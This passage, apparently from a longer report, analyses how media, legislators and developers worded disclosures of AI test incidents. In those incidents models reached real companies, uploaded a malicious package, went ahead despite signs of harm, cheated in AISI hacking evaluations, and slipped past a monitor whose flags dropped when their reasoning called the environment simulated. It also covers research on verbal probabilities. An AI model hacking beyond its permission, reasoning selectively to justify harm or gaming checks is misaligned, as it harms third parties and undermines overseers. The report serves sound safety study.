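PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) opens with the same text as Fortune's story. Its headline doesn't mention a cage either, which suggests that the image came from whoever wrote Fortune's headline. Fortune ran a second story 37 minutes after the first, before half past nine, that gave readers a rather different account of the event. In that story, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, Nolan (2026) wrote that the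 models "broke out" of a supposedly isolated environment, but also explained the misconfiguration and noted that Claude's instructions had ruled out internet access.

Specialist readers got no consistent account either. In the security trade press, *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) had a summary line in which Claude "broke free of sandbox". In the equivalent line of *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, Paganini (2026) wrote that "a misconfigured test let Claude access three real organizations", which is about as short and includes the cause. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) also kept the misunderstanding near the top. Lack of space is therefore a weak reason for omitting the cause.

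The order of information in Anthropic's post may have contributed to the change in wording. The third paragraph says that OpenAI's models had "broken out of an isolated test environment". The statement that Claude made no deliberate attempt to escape comes at the end of the eighth paragraph, and the direct comparison between the two companies' cases comes near the end of the post. A reporter who skimmed the opening would have read about OpenAI's breakout before learning that Anthropic's case was different.

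The post is also inconsistent about which organisations failed to detect the activity. Anthropic wrote in one place that the two organisations it had reached hadn't detected it, and in another that "the affected organizations" hadn't. The post therefore supports both Fortune's first headline, which said that two had missed it, and Nolan's report that none of the affected organisations had detected it.

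A story can keep a company's qualifications and still be wrong. Nolan accurately reported Anthropic's view that the incidents were more of an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that they were due more to the test setup than to the model's conduct. This was the company's early opinion of its own case, and it had revised that opinion by September, so journalists had good reason to attribute the view to Anthropic rather than adopt it.

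In August, 22 members of the House of Representatives wrote to Anthropic about the incidents. Their U.S. House letter (2026) does not use the word "escape", and it mentions both the misunderstanding and the misconfiguration. It does slightly change one phrase. Anthropic had written of "unauthorized access" to other organisations' systems, but the letter says the models gained "unauthorized access to the internet", which sounds as though Claude had overcome a barrier to get online. The members also called the events "no ordinary cybersecurity incidents", which suggests they found the usual label too weak.

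### Does careful wording survive?

Improving the company's vocabulary has little point if journalists will write "cage" whatever the company writes. The best evidence on whether journalists keep a source's wording comes from health news. Universities announce their own findings in press releases, much as AI developers announce their own incidents, and journalists often work from those releases.

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities had issued in 2011. They compared the releases with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause.

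| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that contained it | News stories that contained it when the release did | News stories that contained it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to change behaviour | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal results to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added their own exaggerations far less often than they repeated those in the press release. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so it can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Press officers and journalists may have independently exaggerated some of the same findings.

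*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of changes to press releases. Nine press offices at journals, universities and funders supplied 312 press releases before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of four groups. For the first group, they proposed headlines and main claims that matched the strength of the evidence. For the second, they proposed an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. They proposed both for the third group, and the fourth was a control. They then examined 2,257 news stories.

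News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had proposed matching claims for the press release, compared with 52% in the other groups. The difference was small partly because press offices also adopted cautious wording in the other groups. When the researchers grouped releases by their actual wording, 60% of headlines matched the evidence if the release did, compared with 32% if it didn't. Explicit caveats appeared in 20% of news stories when the release contained one and in almost none when it didn't. These larger differences are correlations, because the press offices chose which suggestions to accept. Cautious claims did not reduce the chance of coverage, which was 55% with or without the proposed changes.

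For AI disclosures, these results are mildly encouraging. A caveat that isn't in the announcement almost never reaches the news, and one that is there appears in only about one story in five. Qualifying the headline and main claim seems to work better than adding a separate warning, which counts against Anthropic's use of footnotes. But a computer program that hacks a company makes a more exciting story than a study of diet and heart disease. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose sober titles in July, and the coverage still used "rogue" and "cage". Journalists also have no independent scientific paper against which to check a developer's account, since the company acts as both researcher and press office.

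### Does the metaphor change the response?

"Cage" and "rogue" may also matter because they suggest what to do next. In a newsletter on the recent incidents, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, describes three ways to picture an AI agent's escape. If the agent is a clever, naughty child, people will chuckle and ask for better parenting, in the form of guardrails. If it is a highly intelligent guard dog that has got over the fence, they will doubt the breeder and want regulation. If it is a chemical that has leaked from a factory, they will ask about negligence and who pays for the damage.

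Fortune's cage metaphor is of the same kind as the guard dog. The Talos author prefers the chemical leak metaphor and regards the unintentional release of something harmful as a failure of engineering and foresight. This directs attention to the company, which can be held to account in a way that a model cannot. Its drawback is that OpenAI's agents looked for a way out, which a chemical doesn't do. The newsletter offers no data showing that readers respond in any of these ways.

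In the standard experiment on the question, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011, *Metaphors We Think With*) gave students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city and asked what the city should do. Both versions of the report had the same statistics, but one described crime as a beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. Nearly three quarters of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police and longer sentences. Only a little over half of those who read about a virus did so, and the rest preferred social reforms. About 3% mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them. In a later experiment, the effect vanished when the metaphor came at the end of the report. If that is right, a metaphor has the most influence when it is in the headline.

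But the finding has not held up well. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, ran four follow-up experiments. They added a version with no metaphor, removed supporting imagery from some of the texts, and in two of the experiments asked for people's preferences before as well as after reading. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 with two new experiments. They updated their materials to allow for a shift in public opinion about crime, and did find an effect.

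An effect that depends this much on the materials is probably small and may be absent for many topics. The result from Steen and colleagues also suggests that any account of an AI breaking into a company may make readers want stricter rules, whether the writer uses "dog", "leak" or "security incident". Talos doesn't consider this possibility. On present evidence, the factual errors a word introduces, such as implying a broken barrier where there was none, are a better reason to avoid it than its power as a metaphor.

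### The charge of advertising

A different complaint is that the companies like the dramatic version because they sell capability, and a model that breaks out of a secure computer must be very capable. Landymore wondered whether the limited release of Mythos Preview was responsible development or "an expertly-executed hype maneuver". Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) collects several such accusations. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has its own reasons to criticize American companies, but the critics it quotes are British and American.

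Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London thought the real story was OpenAI's failure to contain its own test, which harmed a third party. He added that the warning about the unreleased model's abilities "conveniently serves as an ad for it". OpenAI's Sam Altman had earlier made a similar criticism of Anthropic, accusing it of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos and comparing it to a firm that builds a bomb and then sells bomb shelters. Three months after Mythos appeared, OpenAI announced an incident involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and, in the same post, encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models.

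Sceptics also doubted that Mythos was as exceptional as Anthropic implied. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* sets out one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch led to no catastrophe.

One reply is that these disclosures hurt the companies that make them. When Anthropic published its July post, both companies were preparing to sell shares at expected valuations of more than a trillion dollars each, and Nolan thought the incidents could threaten those plans. OpenAI accepted stricter controls "at the cost of research velocity". The House members called for hearings and an investigation into Anthropic's "culpability". In a follow-up letter, they described the company's answers as "troubling on its own terms" and quoted its wording back to it. A frightening reputation can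 also reduce sales. According to the senators' letter, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models over a security concern, and the company had to disable both for everyone. The department took 18 days to fully lift the restrictions.

These drawbacks make it hard to believe that anyone staged an incident or confessed to one for the publicity, but the complaint about wording still stands. Hugging Face had already published its account of the attack, so OpenAI had little hope of keeping quiet, but it could still choose how to describe what happened. A company can also lose favor with regulators while gaining it with customers. PRmoment's *Communications lessons from Mythos on power, control and risk*, from the public relations trade press, makes this point about Mythos, where the message gave Anthropic a strategic advantage but also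 more exposure to regulation.

The July posts only partly fit the advertising theory. Anthropic stressed that Claude had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. This seems more like an attempt to look less culpable than OpenAI, since it does little to promote Claude's hacking skill. OpenAI used strong words for what its models could do ("unprecedented", "state-of-the-art") and mild ones for what the company had let happen ("security incident", "partner"). Any developer that writes its own incident reports is likely to do the same, so the mild words deserve as much suspicion as the strong ones.

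### What is known about readers

None of these disclosures, stories, letters and essays cites a survey or experiment on how the public or legislators understand "escape" in AI news. The claim that people misread the word is an inference from writers' mistakes in the coverage, and readers may have been more or less careful than the writers.

A few online comments give some evidence of how readers understood the disclosures. In the comments at thezvi, the newsletter of the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, one reader contrasted Mythos, which had emailed a researcher about its escape, with a model that hacked a website to steal test answers. Another pointed out that the email "was the intended thing to do", because the testers had told Mythos to send it. Somebody similarly corrected the Lemmy commenter who denied that there had been any escape, by quoting the card. Other readers with access to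 the source could correct these mistakes, but people who argue about system cards on forums are hardly typical readers.

The letters from Congress are slightly better evidence about legislators. The House members cited Anthropic's post directly, kept its account of the misconfiguration and challenged the basis for its claim that the models had misunderstood their situation. The members, or more likely their staff, had read the post carefully. The letters show little about the several hundred members who didn't sign, many of whom probably saw only the headlines.

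Researchers could run a direct, inexpensive test with existing materials. They could show one group the Associated Press text under Fortune's headline and another group the same text under PBS's, then ask both groups whether Claude had to get through a barrier to reach the internet.

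## Words that credit a model with beliefs and motives

On 30 July, Anthropic explained its models' attacks on real companies by saying that Claude "believed everything it initially encountered was part of the simulation". On 9 September, it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". Any reader can understand "believed", but Anthropic didn't have enough evidence to use the word, which is a different fault from the one in "escape" or "containment".

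"Believed", "reckless", "deceptive", "cheated" and "rogue" can be shorthand for what a model did, or they can be claims about its inner state. People who say that a chess program wants to protect its queen are normally describing its moves, and needn't think that it really wants anything. Philosophers call this taking the intentional stance, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes as predicting a system's behaviour by modelling it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The distinction is easier to overlook with a language model, because the model writes fluent explanations of its own conduct.

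| Word | As shorthand for behaviour | As a claim about an inner state |
|---|---|---|
| Believed | The model wrote and acted as if something were true | It held that thing to be true |
| Reckless | It went ahead despite a warning or an obvious danger | It knew about the risk and accepted it |
| Deceptive | It produced something likely to mislead people | It knew the truth and meant to mislead them |
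| Cheated | It broke the rules of a task to get a result | It knew the rules and meant to get round them |
| Rogue | It acted outside its instructions | It had turned against the people in charge of it |

Anyone deciding how much to blame a model, or its developer, needs to know which sense the writer means. A security tester who breaks into a company believing it is a practice target has made a bad mistake, but one who suspects the company is real and carries on anyway has done something worse.

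### What Claude "believed"

Anthropic's evidence in July was mainly the models' chain of thought, the text that a model writes while it works through a task. In that text, Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. Anthropic concluded that its models had acted on a "false belief" and had reached it "arguably reasonably", since their instructions ruled out internet access. This conclusion supported the company's view that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because if Claude had only misunderstood where it was, the main thing to fix was the test setup.

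The July post already contained a reason for doubt. Mythos 5 had written that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then wrote that the internet was probably fake, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year. The House members who wrote to Anthropic in August were right to ask how the company knew what its models had understood.

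For the September assessment, Anthropic tested the model's explanation. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action from the incident, one at a time and without the history, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as likely real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of them as real. It could recognise the evidence, but mostly didn't when its context included the task and its own earlier steps.

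The researchers also reran the model from chosen points in the incident with altered evidence. In reruns from just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, they added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. If the attack had depended on a belief that nothing was real, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks.

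Stronger evidence did reduce them. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. "Believed" was therefore not simply false, because what Mythos 5 wrote about its surroundings had some connection to what it did, though a much looser one than the July post implied.

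The model's answers to questions were no more reliable. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, the model answered that harm was possible 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the model's operators wouldn't read. When the model gave some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted that answer in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called this a lazy hedge and lowered the figure to 1 or 2%.

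The evidence from inside the model is the weakest. One of Anthropic's tools turns a model's internal activity into a paragraph of ordinary English. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of them the tool's paragraph indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic warns that the tool can make things up and treats the result as inconclusive on its own. It trusts such tools less than it trusts the chain of thought.

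Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment. One is "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is "recklessness", in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm. In its correction, the company stops well short of saying that Claude lied. It still names a configuration error as the immediate cause, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

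In July, Anthropic used "believed" for all three models, but the word turned out to fit some better than others. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrote that the company was part of the exercise. In reruns, the model engaged with the target 69% of the time without proof that the company was real and 67% with it. A notice that access was not permitted cut the figure to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. "Claude believed it had permission" is therefore a good summary of how Opus 4.7 behaved. Yet when the researchers asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model admitted every time that it had none.

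A rule about evidence might have prevented the July mistake, but a glossary entry for "believed" wouldn't have, because Anthropic and its readers already agreed on what the word meant. The sentence "Claude wrote that the systems were simulated" was true in July and is still true, and it lets readers question whether to trust what Claude wrote.

An automated monitor that Anthropic tested made much the same error as the one in the July post. The monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did because it classified the activity as allowed when the reasoning referred to a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

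Even a careful account of behaviour can claim too much if it rests on a single run. In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped after identifying its target as real. When the company reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

### Two attempts at a definition

Anthropic had defined one of these words, "reckless", months earlier in a footnote in the Mythos Preview card. It applies the word to a model that appears to ignore safety constraints that are explicit or plain common sense. Anthropic adds, in a caveat that Futurism left out, that it uses the term "somewhat loosely" and generally implies nothing about the model's reasoning, so it means the word in the behavioural sense. But in everyday use, and often in law, a reckless person knew about the danger, so readers have to set aside that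 part of the word's usual meaning.

On the next page, Anthropic writes that earlier versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive". This is a claim about an inner state, based on internal activity that the company associates with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Readers therefore have to take "reckless" loosely but "aware" literally, and only "reckless" has a footnote explaining how to read it.

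The September definition of recklessness requires only that the model persist when harm is possible, not that it ignore a constraint. Anthropic then calls Opus 4.7 reckless for attacking "a system it believed was real", so the label depends on what the model believed. In five months, one company had changed its definition and moved at least partly from a behavioural sense to one based on belief, and keeping a term fixed across many companies would be harder.

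The UK's AISI defines cheating more precisely. In its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats if it takes an action outside the scope of a task, or one the rules explicitly forbid, to reach a goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to allow. AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". An automated monitor searched records of the institute's hacking tests for such actions.

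All five models in the analysis attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cases. Because of the definition, readers can tell what the percentages count, which they can't with most uses of "cheated".

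The definition was less successful at replacing the everyday meaning of "cheat". CyberScoop's *AI models keep getting caught cheating* quotes the definition in full but still seems to use the word in its everyday sense. It says that models will "deceive their own users", and a chart caption says that all of them showed "some level of deception". The article leaves out AISI's statement about intent.

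The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* also explains the definition, but reports that most models "would not admit they had done anything wrong". This wording implies that the models knew they had done wrong. AISI had found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and suggested that some may have misunderstood what the rules allowed. The Decoder stayed closer to the source, referring to "shortcuts, workarounds, or actions that were explicitly prohibited". Three articles are a small sample, and they are evidence only about writers, not readers.

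AISI also makes the everyday sense of "cheating" hard to avoid. It writes that, to its knowledge, no model has "successfully cheated" in its published results, by which it means cheated without getting caught. Getting caught implies having something to hide, which isn't part of the definition of cheating.

A neutral term avoids this problem but may not reach the headline. AISI used "unsanctioned" to describe the conduct of agents that had targeted real people online. Lagonsin (2026) repeated that word in the first sentence of *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, but used "rogue" in the headline. The security expert Bruce Schneier also used "rogue" in the title of *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026). In the text, he quotes "unsanctioned behavior" and adds his own term, "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish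 in a way that nobody wanted. "Genie" is a better metaphor than "rogue" for a model that pursues its task too hard.

### Do human-like descriptions change readers' minds?

Critics of this language worry that it makes people trust AI too much or blame the wrong party. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI in human terms, warns that phrases such as "the AI decided" can draw blame away from the people who built or ran the system. Experiments give only limited support for this claim, though it sounds plausible.

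Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, invented eight pairs of AI products and described each product in two ways, once in human-like terms and once without them. They showed 954 people each pair, with one product described in each style, and asked which product they would trust. Participants choosing for themselves picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, which is not a significant difference. The researchers found a preference for words that portray a machine as thinking, such as "know", "believe" and "decide", but it came from the first of their two studies, where those words described a recommendation system and a personal assistant. The preference almost disappeared in the second study, which used such words for other products.

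Wording that credits a model with beliefs and motives may affect blame more than trust. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) described an art program to some readers as a tool and to others as an artist. The second group assigned more responsibility to the program and less to the human artist who used it. They also assigned more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, which suggests that such wording may not shield an AI company from blame for its model.

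The experiment that most resembles an incident report has weaker results than its summary suggests. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, had 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a medical program whose advice put people in hospital. In one version the program "made an error when it recommended" a dangerous cure, while in the other the recommendation "was generated by" the program. The average responsibility assigned to the AI was almost identical, at 50 and 49 out of 100. In a statistical model that accounted for experience with AI, the first wording increased the responsibility that students who knew little about AI assigned to the program. It also reduced the responsibility assigned to the company, although the company's raw average was slightly higher with that wording, at 72 against 69. The finding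 about inexperienced readers deserves a larger study, since a standard vocabulary would be meant to help them.

A larger and more recent experiment found little effect from such wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 718 Americans before and after they read several pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Across both technologies, the data favoured little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including responsibility for harm, loss of human control and the value of safety testing, and were inconclusive on the other.

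A separate group of 97 people read openly alarming articles about AI. Afterward they had a worse opinion of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so a single session of reading can change people's views. Hou and colleagues suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. They also allow that months of exposure to human-like language could have an effect their experiment couldn't detect. For language models alone, the results were inconclusive on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility, two of the measures most relevant to safety disclosures.

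People also seem reluctant to excuse developers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants who saw an AI as a main cause of harm still held its developer causally responsible. When a developer was added to the story, participants assigned less responsibility to the human user, but their judgment of the AI was largely unchanged.

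These results make it hard to argue for banning "decided" or "thinks" from disclosures for the sake of readers. They are weaker evidence about "Claude believed it was in a simulation", because Inie, Hou and their colleagues tried to keep the facts the same and change only the style, while Anthropic's sentence added a fact that worked as an excuse. Mental words may also differ in kind. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) separate "experience", such as emotion and consciousness, from "intelligence", such as reasoning and planning, and "believed" seems closer to the second group. An experiment on disclosures would need to compare "Claude believed the systems were simulated" with "Claude wrote that the systems were simulated", then ask readers who was at fault.

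### Whether to avoid the words

Such language can mislead researchers even if it doesn't mislead the public. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. In one exciting early report, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace had hoped for similar results from his own chimpanzee, but when he reviewed recordings of its sessions, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

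Summerfield and colleagues, who work at AISI, think some AI researchers also rely too much on anecdotes and read human traits into what they see. They object to "unwarranted mentalistic language" and ask for control conditions and clearer theories. They say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. Anthropic's correction fits their argument, because the July claim rested on a few transcripts and weakened once the company added comparisons.

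The opposing argument is that some dangers cannot be described without these words. A model may give the same false answer by mistake or to mislead, and the difference lies in what the model takes to be true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* acknowledges that a model's beliefs are much less stable than a person's and can change with a few words of context. It still concludes that strategic deception is difficult to consider at all without talk of mental states.

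*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that early language models were too inconsistent for talk of beliefs to be very useful, but that highly capable ones behave coherently enough for such talk to predict their actions well. It does not claim that models have beliefs in the way humans do. If these findings are right, the case for banning the words has weakened as models have improved.

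Banning these words could hide a pattern like the one in Anthropic's later tests. In simulated versions of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. In every one of those runs, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake. Anyone trying to prevent another incident would want to know that. But Anthropic can report the pattern as what the model "stated", and in September it mostly did, though it still used "believed" in places. Anthropic also points out that the tests are flawed because the environment really was fake, so the model was right.

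The word "stated" doesn't fit every case. Opus 4.7 behaved differently when the evidence about whether it had permission changed, and "believed it had permission" describes this better than a report of what it wrote. A sensible rule would be to allow "believed" where researchers have changed the evidence and seen the model's behaviour change in response, and to require "wrote" or "acted as if" elsewhere. This wouldn't settle what a belief is, and Anthropic says its own researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold one.

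## How readers understand words such as "likely" and "rare"

Psychologists call words such as "likely" and "rare" verbal probabilities. A writer and a reader can agree on a sentence that uses one of these words while having very different odds in mind. The best-known case of such a misunderstanding comes from the early years of the CIA.

### The "serious possibility" of an invasion

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who belonged to the CIA board that had worked on the text, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a senior State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent answered that they were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his colleagues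 had taken the phrase to mean a much lower chance.

Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about a 20% chance of an attack to an 80% chance. They had all approved the same sentence, although some thought an attack unlikely and others expected one. Kent found this more disturbing than the State Department's misreading, because the board had already issued more than two dozen estimates and might have agreed only on their wording. The invasion never came, but that doesn't show whose odds were right, since an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five.

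Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to the words. They began with 11 phrases and looked for odds to match, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each give or take 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible" for cases where the analyst couldn't give any odds, and forbade putting adjectives such as "serious" in front of it.

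Some colleagues wanted to print the chart inside the back cover of every estimate. Others laughed at it, and a group Kent called the "poets" objected that he was giving language a false precision. He admitted they had one very good argument, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer defines it. Rank was also a problem, because no drafter could tell the head of the CIA that his handwritten revision used a forbidden phrase. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary but kept pestering people individually.

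The chart might have worked better for some words than for others. Wark surveyed how people understood the vocabulary of intelligence reports in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. He found general agreement about "probable" and its near equivalents but a lot of disagreement about other terms.

### How far people disagree

Psychologists have since put Kent's question to much larger groups. *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967) reports the numbers that 188 people gave for 41 words and phrases. On average, they put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. If the two phrases were mirror images, "quite unlikely" would have averaged 21%. A writer who rewords a sentence to describe what won't happen may therefore change the odds that readers infer.

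Averages hide the disagreement between individuals. Ruth Beyth-Marom found in 1982 that even professional forecasters put widely differing numbers on the same phrase. The largest collection of evidence on laypeople comes from medicine. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies. The average reading of "likely" was 72%, of "possible" 43%, of "unlikely" 18% and of "rare" 10%. Individual readings of "rare" ranged from 0 to 80%, and of "common" from 10 to 100%, so what some people call rare is more frequent than what others call common.

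Those extremes exaggerate the usual disagreement. Only four of the studies reported individual ranges, and one careless answer can stretch a range. Study averages are harder to distort, but they also varied a good deal, from 7 to 21% for "rare" and from 34 to 71% for "common".

People seem not to notice how differently they interpret these words. In 1988, Brun and Teigen asked doctors to name, for each of 14 phrases, a range that would cover 90% of other doctors' readings. On average, the ranges covered less than 65% of those readings. This helps to explain how Kent's board could approve a phrase without anyone asking what it meant.

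### A phrase as a curve

A single number is also a poor description of what one person means by a word. Someone who says "rare" means 5% will usually accept it for 3% or 8% too. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes each phrase with a curve, called a membership function. The curve gives each probability a value from 0, if the phrase doesn't fit it at all, to 1, if the phrase fits it perfectly.

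To draw the curve, the researchers asked people which of two probabilities the phrase described better, and by how much. In *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) compared this method with a more direct one, in which people rate how well the phrase describes each probability separately. They wanted to know whether the vagueness belonged to the phrase or depended on how they measured it.

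Here is an invented example for the word "rare", with two readers:

| Chance of the event | How well "rare" fits, for reader A | How well "rare" fits, for reader B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

Two readers can give similar numbers for "rare" and still react differently to the same disclosure. If a researcher asked for one number, reader A might say 1% and reader B 5%. If a company then called a failure "rare" when it happened in 10% of cases, reader B would find this normal, while reader A would feel misled. The width of each curve shows how vague the word is for that person, and the gap between the curves shows how far the two people disagree. Real people's curves are usually wide.

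An official definition replaces each reader's curve with a box, whose value is 1 inside the stated range and 0 outside it. In European medicine leaflets, "rare" means a chance of between 0.01% and 0.1%. By that definition, the word doesn't fit a 1% chance at all, though both readers in the example think it fits well. The further the box is from readers' existing curves, the more they have to change how they understand the word.

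### How the event changes the word

The number that people attach to a word also depends on the event it describes. They will probably read a different number into "likely" when a forecaster is talking about rain tomorrow than when the forecast is for an earthquake, because they combine the word with the base rate, which is how often such an event usually happens. In *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, professional weather forecasters judged statements about medical cases, and students judged pairs of forecasts that differed only in how probable the event was beforehand. In both experiments, people read higher numbers into "possible" and stronger terms when the event was more common. The base rate had less effect on words for low chances, such as "rarely".

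This is a sensible way to read a vague word if the reader knows the base rate, but someone reading about a new kind of AI misbehaviour usually doesn't know it.

The seriousness of an outcome also affects how people interpret probability words. Weber and Hilton tested this with 85 students in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990). According to *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, the students estimated the probability a doctor had in mind by phrases such as a "slight chance" of warts, stomach ulcers or skin cancer. Both severity and base rate affected the answers, and students tended to give higher probabilities for severe outcomes. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither factor could explain.

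Severity and base rate are hard to separate because serious illnesses tend to be less common than trivial ones. In 2011, Harris and Corner published experiments that varied an outcome's severity without changing its base rate, and people still gave higher estimates for the more severe outcome. Outside such experiments, the base rate can outweigh severity. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues pooled, people put the chance of a "rare" event at 10% if it was severe and 14% if it was mild. For a "common" event, the estimates were 43% and 50%. This is presumably because patients know that seizures are less frequent than headaches. These gaps are modest, and the estimates for "rare" overlap too much to prove a difference.

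Listeners may also suspect that a speaker is softening bad news. Andreadis and colleagues cite an experiment in which polite speakers conveyed lower risks than less polite ones. Readers who allow for this will assume that bad outcomes are more likely than stated, and they have an obvious reason to do so when a company describes the dangers of its own product.

Context also affects the impression a number makes. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people an expert's numerical forecast and asked them to say in words how certain the event felt. The answers changed with the context. A number makes the writer's claim precise, but readers still have to judge whether the probability is high.

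### Phrases that point towards or away from an event

Two phrases can suggest the same odds and still lead readers to different conclusions. "There is some chance that the safeguard will fail" makes people think of ways it might fail, while "It is doubtful that the safeguard will fail" makes them think of reasons it won't. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun called this property directionality and argued that most probability phrases are either positive, like "possible" and "a chance", or negative, like "doubtful" and "not certain".

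In one experiment, people read about a possible treatment for migraine. Some were told there was "some possibility" that it would help, and others that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would. Readers gave the two phrases similar probabilities, but far more of those who read "some possibility" recommended the treatment. A speaker can therefore encourage or discourage a choice without changing the stated odds, and perhaps without meaning to.

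It isn't clear how much a phrase's direction (whether it is positive or negative) is independent of the probability it expresses. Phrases for high chances are mostly positive, and many phrases for low chances are negative. Budescu, Karelitz and Wallsten (2003), in *Predicting the directionality of probability words from their membership functions*, tried to predict a phrase's direction from a curve showing how well the phrase fits each probability. To the extent that this is possible, direction depends partly on which probabilities the phrase fits. But "a small chance" is positive and "unlikely" is negative, even though they fit similar probabilities, so a list that defines terms only by their probabilities leaves writers some freedom to slant a sentence.

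### Why speakers use words and listeners want numbers

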